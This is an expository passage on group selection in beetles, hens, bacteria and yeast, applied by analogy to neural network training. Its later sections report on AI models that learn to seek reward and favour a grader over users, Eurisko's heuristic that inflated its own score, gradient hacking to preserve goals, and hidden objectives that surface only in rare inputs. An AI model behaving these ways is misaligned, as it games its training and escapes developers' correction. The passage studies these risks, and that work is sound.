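Hens that share a cage can injure or kill one another by pecking, so farmers often trim their beaks. Breeding from the best individual layers can make the problem worse. Suppose nine docile hens share a cage and each lays 240 eggs a year. If one of them were aggressive, she would lay 20 more by taking extra food, but the other eight would each lay 10 fewer.

| Aggressive hens in the cage | Eggs per docile hen | Eggs per aggressive hen | Eggs from the whole cage |
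|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | – | 2,160 |
| 3 | 210 | 240 | 1,980 |
| 6 | 180 | 210 | 1,800 |
| 9 | – | 180 | 1,620 |

In any cage that mixes aggressive and non-aggressive hens, an aggressive hen lays the most eggs. Breeding from the top hen in each cage therefore spreads aggression, until every hen is aggressive and lays 180 eggs. Breeding from the cages with the highest totals reduces aggression, because each aggressive hen lowers her cage's total by 60 eggs.

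Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports an experiment on White Leghorn hens that began in 1982. Each cage held the offspring of one father, and Muir kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement coming by the third. Mortality was 9.1% in an unselected line kept in single-hen cages, so the selected hens survived about as well together as ordinary hens did alone. Muir suggested that the selected hens might no longer need beak-trimming.

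Annual output rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen placed in a cage. The hens laid more often, on 68% of days instead of 52%, but most of the gain came from their living longer, for 348 days of the year instead of 169.

Muir's control hens lived alone, so they can't show whether conditions in the shared cages also improved over the years. Craig and Muir (1996), in a behavioural study also titled *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, made a more direct comparison after seven generations. They housed selected, unselected and commercial hens, all with intact beaks, in the same kinds of cage, some alone and some in groups of twelve. In a companion paper on these stocks, they reported fewer deaths from pecking among the selected hens.

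Group selection and kin selection also overlapped closely in the hen experiment. Cage-mates were sisters or half-sisters, so a gene for docility mostly benefited hens that also carried it, and selecting among cages meant selecting among families. If the hens in each cage had been unrelated, the cages would have differed less and the response to selection would probably have been slower.

### Cheating bacteria as founders of new groups

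Wade and Muir only chose among groups of animals that already reproduced. Paul Rainey and his colleagues asked whether a group of cells could acquire a life cycle of its own. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which soon uses up the oxygen in a tube of still broth. Mutants that overproduce a glue stay attached after dividing and form a mat at the surface, where they have access to air. Making glue takes resources, so cells in the mat that lose the ability grow faster. These cheats spread until the mat collapses.

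In the experiment by Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, the mat served as a body and the cheats as its germline. Each generation took nine days and began with a single type of mat-forming cell. A mat could reproduce only if it was intact and contained cheats after six days. The experimenters then moved only the cheats to a fresh tube, where new mat-forming mutants had to arise within three days. The most common of these founded the next mat.

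At first, each step depended on a chance mutation. In a trial, all 120 separate lines died out by the sixth generation, mostly because they produced no cheats in time. For the main experiment, Hammerschmidt and colleagues divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population replaced it. About five of the eight lines failed in each generation, so selection between lines was strong.

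After ten generations, group fitness (measured as the number of new mats a line produced in competition with a marked strain) had risen, while cell fitness (measured as the number of cells in a mat after six days) had fallen. Bourrat and colleagues now interpret the fall in cell fitness as a fall in short-term cell growth only.

A control experiment used the same number of lines, replacement of failed lines and narrow bottleneck, but mat-forming cells founded both stages and cheats were not carried forward. Group fitness and cell fitness both rose. Mats did better because their cells grew better, and the mats also took longer to produce cheats. Selection on groups therefore reduced cell growth only when the life cycle required something fast growth did not supply, in this case reliable switching between two kinds of cell.

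The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. A mutation in a DNA-repair gene, *mutS*, made copying errors more common in runs of the DNA letter G. A run of seven Gs lies in a gene that controls glue production. Gaining a G turned the gene off and produced cheats, and losing it again restored the mat-forming type. Producing cheats had started as a breakdown of cooperation but was now part of the group's development. When the researchers repaired *mutS*, the line switched less reliably.

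In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and Rainey (2018) changed one step by pooling the surviving mats of each population before collecting the cheats, then using the mixture to start all eight tubes of the next stage. The mats still grew from one type of cell and had a germline. After ten generations, however, group fitness had not changed significantly and cell fitness had risen.

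Pooling removed the differences between groups. All eight tubes received the same mixture, so the mat-forming cells that became most numerous won, whichever mat they descended from. Ancestral strains with denser mat-forming cells tended to switch more slowly (a correlation of −0.71 across 15 strains), so selection for numbers worked against the life cycle. A one-cell bottleneck separates cheats from cooperators, but this can't help a group whose offspring are then pooled with those of every other group.

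### Ecological scaffolding

The mats reproduced only with help from the experimenters, who supplied the separate tubes, made the transfers and replaced failed lines. Rainey and his colleagues call such an arrangement an ecological scaffold, because the environment gives groups the variation, reproduction and inheritance that they lack. Their natural example is a pond where each reed supports one mat. When a mat sinks, cells from another can drift over and take its place.

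Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2020), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, modelled the simplest version of these experiments. One cell colonises each patch of food, and its descendants multiply until the food is gone, then begin to die. At fixed intervals, cells chosen at random from all the survivors each colonise a new patch. Within a patch, a faster-growing mutant always outcompetes its neighbours.

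Whether fast or slow growth spreads depends on the time between dispersals. With the starting growth rate, a patch held the most cells after 16.5 units of time. When dispersal came after 10 units, fast growers did better both within and between patches, and the growth rate rose to the maximum the model allowed. When dispersal came after 30 units, patches of fast growers had largely starved, and patches of slow growers supplied most of the founders. Slow growth then spread, even though fast growers outcompeted slow growers in every patch that contained both. For slow growth to spread, cells did not need to recognise their relatives, punish cheats or stick to their neighbours.

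### Snowflake yeast

The best-known experiments on the origin of multicellularity select for size. In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues grew ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast in shaken tubes. Each day they let the tubes stand briefly and kept only the cells that sank fastest. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days the clusters, which are the snowflake yeast described earlier, had taken over all ten populations.

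Ratcliff's team grew its groups together, whereas the *Pseudomonas* researchers kept each group in its own tube. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, a later study using the same method, estimates that about 400,000 clusters of the ancestral strain competed at once. The experimenters also did not need to impose a bottleneck, because snowflake clusters break into fragments that each descend from one cell.

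Group traits kept evolving for as long as the selection lasted. Bozdag and colleagues reported in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023) that after 600 days, or about 3,000 generations, yeast populations that could not use oxygen had evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, about 20,000 times larger than those of their ancestors. The cells had become longer, and the branches had grown around one another, so breaking one connection no longer split the cluster.

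Tong and colleagues followed the experiment to 1,000 days in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (2025). In ten populations, yeast with four sets of chromosomes instead of two appeared within the first 50 days and persisted for the next 950. Laboratory yeast usually lose extra sets. In this experiment, the extra sets made cells larger and longer, which made clusters larger, so selection for size preserved them.

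The snowflake yeast experiments didn't require policing, but they began with clonal groups, so they don't show that selection for size could have overcome conflict among unrelated cells. Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, tested this by comparing 20 populations of snowflake yeast with 20 populations of a strain whose cells form groups by sticking to whichever cells they meet. For 24 weeks, both went through daily rounds of growth followed by selection for rapid sinking. Snowflake yeast adapted mainly through better survival in the sinking stage, which depends on the group, while the sticky yeast adapted almost entirely through faster cell growth.

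Another species, the dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis*, evolved both ways of forming groups. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes ten populations under a similar regime. Clusters appeared in all ten within about 70 generations. Each cluster was clonal, but the clusters then stuck to one another and sank faster together. Fast-growing single cells could sink with them, and these free-riders coexisted with the clusters. Descent from one cell had removed conflict inside each cluster, but conflict returned when clusters joined with cells from other lineages.

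### Robot teams and digital cells

Relatedness and the level of selection usually change together in living groups. Waibel, Floreano and Keller varied them independently in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2009). They evolved control programs for teams of simulated robots that foraged for objects. Each team consisted of either clones or robots with different programs, and they bred from either the best individuals or the best teams. They tested the four combinations on tasks that called for no cooperation, tasks that called for cooperation, and tasks that called for cooperation that reduced the helper's own fitness.

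The best combination depended on the task. Teams of clones did best when the task required altruism between robots. Mixed teams with selection on individuals did well when each robot could forage alone.

In a team of clones, choosing the best robot or the best team to copy makes little difference, because every robot in a team has the same program. A robot that scores higher than its team-mates does so by luck, which its offspring don't inherit. In a mixed team, breeding from the best individuals favours robots that collect objects for themselves while others help. Breeding from the best teams removes this advantage, but gives a useless member of a good team as many offspring as the member that did the work. Developers who train teams of AI agents face a similar choice between rewarding each agent and rewarding the whole team.

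Groups of computer programs can also evolve to reproduce as units. *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (Moreno and Ofria, 2021) describes a system in which each "cell" is a small self-copying program on a grid. A cell that has collected enough resource can place a copy on a neighbouring square, destroying any cell already there. The parent cell can keep the copy in its own group or expel it to found a new group. Earlier experiments by Heather Goldsby and colleagues had confined each group to a separate space and seeded new groups automatically. In Moreno and Ofria's system, the cells' behaviour determines both group size and group reproduction.

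The experiments used four sets of conditions, two of which rewarded groups for reaching a medium size. In all four, cells in a group's interior, where a new copy would usually destroy a fellow member, reproduced less than cells at the edge. Cells also gave more resource to members of their group than to unrelated neighbours, even when those members were not immediate relatives. In two strains, many cells destroyed themselves, accounting for 2% of deaths in one and 15% in the other.

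Restraint therefore evolved even without a reward for group size, but the system favoured groups in other ways. Cells could recognise members of their own group. As groups aged, they lost the ability to grow and then to collect resources, which regularly opened space for new groups. These rules acted as a scaffold, though a looser one than separate tubes.

### What made selection between groups effective

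The experiments differ in several respects at once, but the bacterial and yeast studies include comparisons in which little else changed.

| Groups | How a new group starts | Groups in competition | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour beetles | 16 adults from a chosen population | 48 in each treatment | Population size changed in the selected direction |
| Hens | Offspring of chosen families | Families within one breeding line | Fewer deaths, more eggs |
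| *Pseudomonas*, lines kept apart | One type of cell from the line's own cheats | 8 in each population | Group fitness rose, cell fitness fell |
| *Pseudomonas*, lines pooled | One type of cell from the pooled cheats | 8 in each population | Group fitness unchanged, cell fitness rose |
| Snowflake yeast | A fragment descended from one cell | About 400,000 in the ancestral strain | Mainly better group survival |
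| Sticky yeast | Cells that happen to meet | Many in each tube | Mainly faster cell growth |

High relatedness helped, but the experiments with pooled bacteria show that it was not enough. Groups also had to stay separate long enough for their success as groups to determine which cells founded the next generation. When groups exchanged members, selection mostly favored fast-growing cells, as the two-level Price equation predicts. The beetle experiments show that group selection can work on non-clonal groups if the experimenter selects strongly enough.

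Luck affects the outcome more when there are fewer groups. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues, 2025) describes a *Pseudomonas* population in which seven of the eight lines failed in the fifth generation. The survivor's descendants refilled the tubes and made up 11 of the surviving lines at the end of the experiment, but showed no clear improvement over their ancestor. A single lucky survivor would matter far less among 400,000 clusters. Pentz and colleagues found that bottlenecks also made chance more important in snowflake yeast.

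### When selection on groups weakens or stops

Doulcier and colleagues took the most successful line from the 2014 experiment, which had the genetic switch, and ran it for another ten generations. Few lines in tubes of the original size now failed, so there was little selection between lines. After the third generation, their mats began to collapse more often and they switched less reliably. The researchers attribute this to selection among cells, which continued within each line while selection between lines had almost ceased.

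In wider tubes, where mats were harder to sustain and many lines failed at first, the same switching line improved instead. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because harmful mutations could have caused some of the decline in the original tubes. The line was already close to its best there and had an unusually high mutation rate.

The same experiment shows how strongly the regime favoured switching. Doulcier and colleagues repaired *mutS* in some lines and grew them in the wide tubes. In the second generation, one line acquired a mutation in another repair gene, *mutL*, and every line alive at the end descended from it. Without that mutation, all these lines would have died out by the third generation. Reversing the *mutL* mutation, a change of one DNA letter, removed most of the improvement.

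Some group traits last much longer after the selection that produced them ends. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, two of five populations of single-celled algae evolved clusters after about 750 generations with a predator, while no control population did. The clustered strains remained multicellular through four years in the laboratory without predators. In *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*, algae that had become multicellular in thick fluid were still multicellular after 70 generations in ordinary fluid. Forming a cluster may reduce a cell's fitness only slightly in these conditions, or it may be hard for mutations to reverse. Neither result shows that restraint that substantially lowers an individual's fitness would last as long.

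Theorists call the change from an imposed group trait to a self-sustaining one endogenisation. *Individuality Through Ecology* (2024) gives the example of cells that evolve a material to hold themselves together and so no longer need separate patches. Endogenisation doesn't follow automatically from scaffolding. In the model in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, altruistic cells that spread when food was scarce and groups dispersed would remain vulnerable to selfish mutants if food became plentiful.

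In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) worked out when a trait survives the removal of its scaffold, the ecological conditions that favoured it. In their model, a particle in a patch of food either copies itself or leaves for an empty patch. If each particle has a fixed chance of copying itself, selection adjusts that chance to the size of the patch over generations. When patches return to their original size, the chance returns to its original value.

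The result changes if particles can respond to whether they are alone. In a variant of the model, a fully coordinated particle always copies itself when alone and always leaves when it is not. In large patches, with 100 units of food, selection favours full coordination only if the population is already substantially coordinated. If the particles start out independent, selection moves the population slightly away from coordination, because intermediate degrees of coordination do worse than either extreme. In small patches, with 20 units, selection favours full coordination from any starting point. A population therefore stays coordinated after returning to large patches if it has spent long enough in small ones, and otherwise reverts.

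Small patches don't have to be common for this to happen. In a simulation with patches of many sizes, coordinated particles evolved only in the small ones, then spread into larger ones and displaced the original type. But the groups in the model usually contained only one or two particles at a time, and the lasting effect tended to disappear when groups were large.

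## What training selects in a single neural network

The researchers who bred groups of beetles, hens and bacteria chose which groups reproduced, but the members of each group still competed to leave descendants. The parts of a neural network don't compete this way during ordinary training. Gradient descent adjusts all of them together to lower a single loss, and no cluster of units makes extra copies of itself or takes another cluster's place.

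The Price equation expresses the difference precisely. If the network is the group and its parts are the members, each part has one successor after an update, which is the same part with slightly different parameters. Every part therefore has a fitness of 1, so the equation's first term, the covariance between fitness and a trait, is zero for any trait. All the change is in the second term, which measures how successors differ from their predecessors.

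Training a single network largely lacks the within-group selection that produces cancers and egg-laying workers. A cheating cell in a bacterial mat benefits even while the mat is collapsing, whereas a cluster of units that raised the network's loss would gain nothing, and the next update would tend to weaken its effect. The parts of a network could still have aims of their own, because training changes a part only to the extent that it affects the loss.

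### Gradient descent and natural selection

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to derive a general formula for both learning and selection:

Δ*θ* = **M***f* + *b* + *ξ*.

Here *θ* is a list of parameters and *f* is the force, usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric, **M**, sets how far the parameters move for a given force. The bias, *b*, covers other directed changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier updates, and *ξ* is random noise.

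The first term comes from the covariance in the Price equation. In a population of networks that differ in one parameter, suppose relative fitness rises by 0.5 for each unit of the parameter, and the parameter's variance is 0.04. Selection then raises the parameter's average by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. In a single network on the same slope, one training step with a learning rate (step size) of 0.04 would also raise the parameter by 0.02.

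As the networks in the population become more alike, the relation between fitness and the parameter approaches the slope at a single point. The variance among them also shrinks towards zero, so something else has to set the step size. Basic gradient descent uses the learning rate, which the developer chooses. Newton's method uses the curvature of the performance function. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, uses the history of past gradients, which Frank treats as a population spread over time.

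Frank's formula relates gradient descent to selection between whole networks, not among the parts of one, because each member of his population is a complete set of parameters. Gradient descent also differs from natural selection in that it doesn't need variants that already exist. Under natural selection, a population of identical networks would stop improving until a mutation arose. Gradient descent can improve a single network because the gradient estimates the effect of changes that no existing network has.

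Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, also objects that Frank's law is "taxonomic rather than generative". It can sort an algorithm's steps into force, metric, bias and noise, but it doesn't specify what pattern of births, deaths and mutations would produce them. Grimmer starts from an asexual population and divides it into small sub-populations that drift at random. The sub-populations together evolve as the whole population would only if the variance of their drift equals the variance added by mutation minus any increase in the variance of the sub-population. With noise of this kind, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a sample of the data, faithfully simulates evolution. Adam does so only if its momentum term is also changed.

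The population in Grimmer's proof reproduces asexually, and its genomes have a fixed length. Each offspring inherits its parent's whole genome, apart from mutations, so no gene can be passed to more offspring than another, and none can insert extra copies of itself. Even where the equivalence is exact, gradient descent matches a kind of evolution in which meiotic drive cannot occur.

### Traits that spread through a model's outputs

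Reinforcement learning acts on a kind of population. A language model can give many answers to a prompt, each with some probability, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats each prompt-answer pair as a member of this population.

Let Pr be the probability of a pair before an update and Pr′ its probability afterwards. The ratio *ω* = Pr′/Pr then corresponds to fitness, and its average is 1. If *s* is the pair's score for some trait and Δ*s* is any change in that score, the same algebra as in biology gives the change in the trait's average level, *T*:

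Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E(*ω*Δ*s*),

which is the Price equation with a mean fitness of 1. When the trait is a property of the text itself, such as flattery, the second term vanishes, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones compliment the user. Compliments appear in 40% of all answers. If an update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8, that share rises to 44%, although the reward does not depend on compliments. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's experiment in the Soviet Union, in which foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

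The Price equation has now described training in three ways, depending on what counts as a member of the population:

| Members of the population | Fitness | Where the effect of training appears |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one network | Always 1, as each part has one successor | Entirely in the change from each part to its successor |
| Alternative versions of a whole network | Growth in a version's share of the population | In the covariance, which becomes a gradient step as the versions converge |
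| Outputs of one network | Growth in an output's probability | In the covariance, if each output keeps its trait |

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a simple model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality, not on a separate trait that some answers had. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread in runs where it was more common among good answers and declined in runs where it was more common among bad ones, although the reward was the same in both. A trait that no answer had could not spread.

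### Models that learned to follow wrong hints

The next experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control condition, each prompt also contained a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer. The hint was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer agreed with the hint.

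Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. The training method made an answer more probable if its reward was above the average for the eight answers to that question, and less probable otherwise.

Soubki and colleagues measured how much the hints influenced a model by showing it 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. They recorded how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint pointed to that option than when the hint pointed to another. The measure is 0 if the hint makes no difference and 1 if the model always copies it.

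| Hints correct during training | Runs that came to follow nearly every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The models were capable of learning the arithmetic, since those trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly when given no hint. Copying hints that are right three quarters of the time scores lower, yet two of the three runs trained with such hints ended up copying them.

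The training method may help to explain why. A model that copies every hint gives the same option in all eight answers to a question, so all eight earn the same reward. Since none is above average, the method makes no change, even when the hint is wrong and every answer has failed. Copying could therefore persist once the model did it almost every time, and early chance events could decide which runs kept copying. But three runs per condition are too few to show much about how often this would happen.

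Following hints is only partly a case of hitchhiking, because copying a hint can itself earn reward. A model that can't yet do the arithmetic would be right about 25% of the time by guessing and 75% of the time by copying the hint, whereas the compliments in the earlier example do nothing to make an answer correct. The reward therefore favoured copying, and this habit led the model to follow wrong hints in the test.

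Averaged over the three runs in each condition, the Price equation's final estimate was close to the measured change, differing by less than 0.016. This confirms that researchers can track a trait from samples of a model's answers, but it doesn't test any theory of why the trait spread. The calculation can't forecast the next step because it needs the answers' probabilities after the update as well as before it. The Price equation has the same limit in biology.

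### Features inside the network

Soubki and colleagues also applied the equation to the internal activity of another model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 32,768 features and took its input from a layer about halfway through the model.

Before training, the researchers sampled answers to mathematics word problems and looked for features whose activity correlated with correctness. They followed five features with the strongest positive correlation (0.25 to 0.27), five with the strongest negative correlation (−0.37 to −0.40) and five with almost no correlation. Then they trained the model for 20 updates, again rewarding only correct answers.

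Features that had correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that had correlated with wrong answers became less active. Uncorrelated features stayed close to their starting levels overall. Most of the change occurred in the first three to five updates, though the model's accuracy kept improving. Across three runs, the change calculated from the Price equation for each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change.

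The features' average activity changed because the model wrote different answers, and different answers activate different features. To keep the second term of the equation at zero, the researchers trained only the layers above the one they were measuring, so the part of the network that produced the features did not change. The shift therefore cannot have come from selection among the model's parts, with useful features multiplying and harmful ones dying out.

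In normal training, the layers that produce the features change too. The same concept may then correspond to a different pattern of activity, so a fixed measure can stop detecting it. Soubki and colleagues note that freezing layers to avoid this may be impractical in realistic training. They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. This penalty acts only on what the developer can measure, so it would not affect an objective that leaves the measured trait unchanged.

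### Strategies that spread across environments

A model's answers come from computations inside it, so changing the probability of answers also changes which computations control its behaviour. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) adopts an earlier definition of a cognitive pattern as "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". A pattern's influence is how differently the model would act without it, and training can raise or lower this influence.

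This is the closest that ordinary training comes to selection among parts. The patterns don't make copies, but they can gain or lose shares of control over the same behaviour. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar dynamics for a model's outputs under reinforcement learning, with equations resembling those biologists use for competing types in a population. Under these dynamics, training can make an approach that gives correct answers less probable if it is less general than its competitors.

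Reward-seeking is the strategy that has attracted most attention. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high score and acts on the conclusion, instead of just doing the task. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay, analyzes when this strategy should spread. In its toy model, the network can succeed in each environment (a type of training task) either by using a skill specific to that environment or by first reasoning about the reward. Whichever method it uses more often improves faster, and improvement in one environment partly carries over to similar ones.

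In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts more effective and the specific skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it starts level but improves much faster. Adding environments helps whichever approach carries over better between them. If 1,000 training updates are split evenly across ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 updates of practice. With 100 environments, it gets ten. A strategy that carries over fully gets all 1,000 either way. In the essay's simulations, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

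That result depends on reward-seeking being more effective on average than specific skills and carrying over at least as well. The toy model also assumes that practice at one approach never improves the other, which the essay calls unrealistic. One reader objected that reasoning about the reward may require the specific skill, in which case the reasoning would take effort and add nothing. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic carries over widely, so generality is not unique to reward-seeking.

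Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns this kind of reasoning into a framework for measurement called Trait Selection Decomposition. It divides the change in how often a trait appears into contributions from separate training pressures, so that researchers can compare their sizes. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several models and training procedures. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

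Varying the training tasks has an effect a little like recombination, because a trick that works on only one task helps a strategy little when the task changes at every update. But recombination favours genes that serve the whole organism, whereas varied tasks favour anything that raises the score on most of them, whether or not the developers wanted it.

In real models, reward-seeking can increase during reinforcement learning, but it does not always do so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and that its users or developers preferred another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat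 the result on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect.

### When training suppresses a part's objective

A part of a network behaves as if it had an objective when it consistently pushes the network's output towards some result. The mechanisms described so far imply that training will suppress a conflicting objective only if pursuing it lowers the reward, or raises the loss, on the training examples, and if the update can change that part or something that counteracts it. In reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour must also vary, because there is nothing to compare if every sampled answer serves the objective equally.

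Even when all these conditions hold, training may leave most of the objective in place. Suppose a network's output is the sum of ten parts and should equal 1. Nine parts contribute about 0.11 each, and the tenth contributes −1, so the output is 0. The same increase in any part would reduce the loss equally, so gradient descent raises all ten by 0.1, which leaves the tenth at −0.9.

| | Opposing part | Each of the other nine | Output |
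|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.00 | 0.11 | 0 |
| After training | −0.90 | 0.21 | 1 |
| After long training with a small penalty on large contributions | About 0.10 | About 0.10 | About 1 |

After training, the output is correct and the loss is zero, so the updates stop. The tenth part still pushes in the wrong direction almost as hard as before, but the other nine cancel it. If a new kind of input silenced those nine, the output would be −0.9. Suppressor genes can hide a driver in much the same way, until a cross between species separates them. But a suppressor has to arise by mutation, while gradient descent strengthens the counteracting parts immediately.

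The last row shows how developers can remove the hidden opposition. Many use weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which is higher when parts cancel one another. In the example, it gradually brings all ten parts to the same small positive value. Real networks are far more complex, and a penalty on size applies to harmful and useful parts alike. Soubki and colleagues used no weight decay in either of their language model experiments.

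Training also does not suppress an objective that never affects the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that would do about equally well in training. When two motivations lead to the same behaviour on every training example, they score the same, so the outcome depends on which the model acquires more easily. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that motivations in this family will arise. Developers can also help intended motivations score nearly as well, for example with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits behaviour that would otherwise count as cheating.

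Some objectives might affect behavior only in situations that training rarely or never includes. If a part of the network affected one question in 100,000, it would have less than a 2% chance of affecting any of the 1,600 questions in a run like those in the hint experiment, so training would have almost no opportunity to act on it. The part could stay inactive until conditions changed, as a worker ant's ovaries can.

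A network can therefore behave coherently on its training examples while some of its parts push the output in other directions, because the pressure to perform well applies to the parts' combined output. The ten-part example shows only that gradient descent permits this. How often it happens in large models is an empirical question.

### Cases where parts can gain at others' expense

Parts of some AI systems can gain a larger share of training or credit. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Only those few process the text, so they receive most of the resulting training. An expert that starts slightly better can therefore improve faster, and the router then sends it more text.

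Noam Shazeer and colleagues described this feedback in 2017, when they built language models with up to thousands of experts. They countered it by adding a loss term that penalises uneven use of the experts. This resembles dividing offspring equally within a group, since it limits what any member can gain from an early lead.

Expert routing resembles within-group selection more than ordinary training does, but experts don't usually copy themselves, and the same loss trains both the experts and the router. If the router sent an expert text that others would handle better, the loss would rise, and training would push the router to use that expert less. The main danger is waste, with a few experts processing most of the text while the others hardly learn.

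A clearer case of cheating comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It searched for new ideas using rules of thumb, or heuristics, rather than a neural network, and could also invent new heuristics. Each heuristic had a worth score, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

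Like a driver, this heuristic succeeded by distorting the process that rewarded the parts, without improving the whole. This was possible because Eurisko's heuristics had individual scores and could alter the records that determined those scores. Lenat eventually protected a small part of the program so that heuristics couldn't change it. In gradient descent, the program that calculates the updates is normally outside the network, so a cluster of units has no comparable way to edit the record of its contribution.

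A model, or some part of it, might still indirectly influence its own training in a way that preserves it. AI safety researchers call this possibility gradient hacking. In one version, the model as a whole predicts that training could change its goals and behaves in a way that avoids this. In another, a circuit (a group of connected units that performs some function) persists because any small change to it would raise the loss, perhaps because useful computations depend on it.

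The second version somewhat resembles meiotic drive, because in both, a part persists for reasons other than its benefit to the whole. In fruit flies, inversions tie the *Segregation Distorter* driver to the genes around it, and a circuit might similarly be tied to useful circuits. But a circuit has no rival versions to displace and no offspring to be passed on to, so it could at most stay where it is. Gradient descent also has no direct counterpart to recombination, which might otherwise separate such a circuit from the useful ones.

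Gradient descent doesn't favour resistance to change for its own sake, so a circuit that resists training would have to arise by accident or as a side effect of something useful. An update can also change many parameters together, so training may get past a barrier that blocks any single change. The idea that circuits could evolve ever better defences against training is speculation for now.

### Could training produce subagents?

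A network might also develop parts with their own aims because such parts help it perform well. Kidd's *Selection processes for subagents*, which Kidd describes as rough thoughts, proposes five ways this could happen. Kidd uses "subagents" to mean modules inside a network that each act according to consistent preferences.

One proposal is that the need for speed might lead a network with few layers to work out several plans at once, each in its own module. An animal that meets a predator may similarly have to fight or flee before it has time to plan. If it prepares both responses in parallel, it can choose as soon as it sees how strong the predator is. Kidd suggests testing the proposal by revealing a decisive piece of information only to a network's last layer, then checking whether the earlier layers have split into separate planners.

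A related proposal is that training may find several small circuits more easily than one large circuit. A small circuit fixes fewer parameters, so many more networks contain it. If a complicated goal can be broken into simpler ones, training might produce a circuit for each and something that switches between them. Goals that change over time could have a similar effect. A network that already had a circuit for finding food might add another for avoiding predators, because that would be easier than rebuilding the original.

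The two remaining proposals involve interaction between agents. In the first, a network that has to predict people or other agents might learn internal models of them, which could then influence its own decisions. In the second, a network might perform better if some of its parts criticised the output of others, as when developers train one model to find another's mistakes.

Several of these proposals explain specialisation better than they explain conflict. A module can prepare an escape plan without wanting to escape, and the network can ignore the plan without harm when fighting is better. If the module pushed for escape at the wrong moment often enough in training, the resulting loss would tend to weaken it or strengthen whatever overrules it. A network can also predict what a selfish person will do without becoming selfish. One of Kidd's open questions is when a model of another agent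 would start to shape the network's own choices.

Kidd also leaves open whether modern networks are shallow enough to need parallel planners, and whether gradient descent favours modular networks. It isn't settled whether human brains contain subagents, or whether the concept is useful. A reader of the essay offered a simpler account, in which a mind can consider only one aspect of a possible future at a time. The same future may then seem attractive from one angle and unattractive from another, and people describe this clash as a conflict between subagents.

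Another reader proposed a task that could help test the idea about small circuits. A network receives two sets of numbers and has to find the median of all of them together. If the sets are the same size and every number in one is smaller than every number in the other, the problem splits in two, because the median is halfway between the largest number in the lower set and the smallest in the higher set. The more the sets overlap, the harder the problem is to divide. Researchers could then see whether separate circuits form when the task divides easily and merge when it does not. This would show when training produces separate modules, but further experiments would be needed to find out whether any of them pursued an objective of its own.

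## Teams and populations of AI agents

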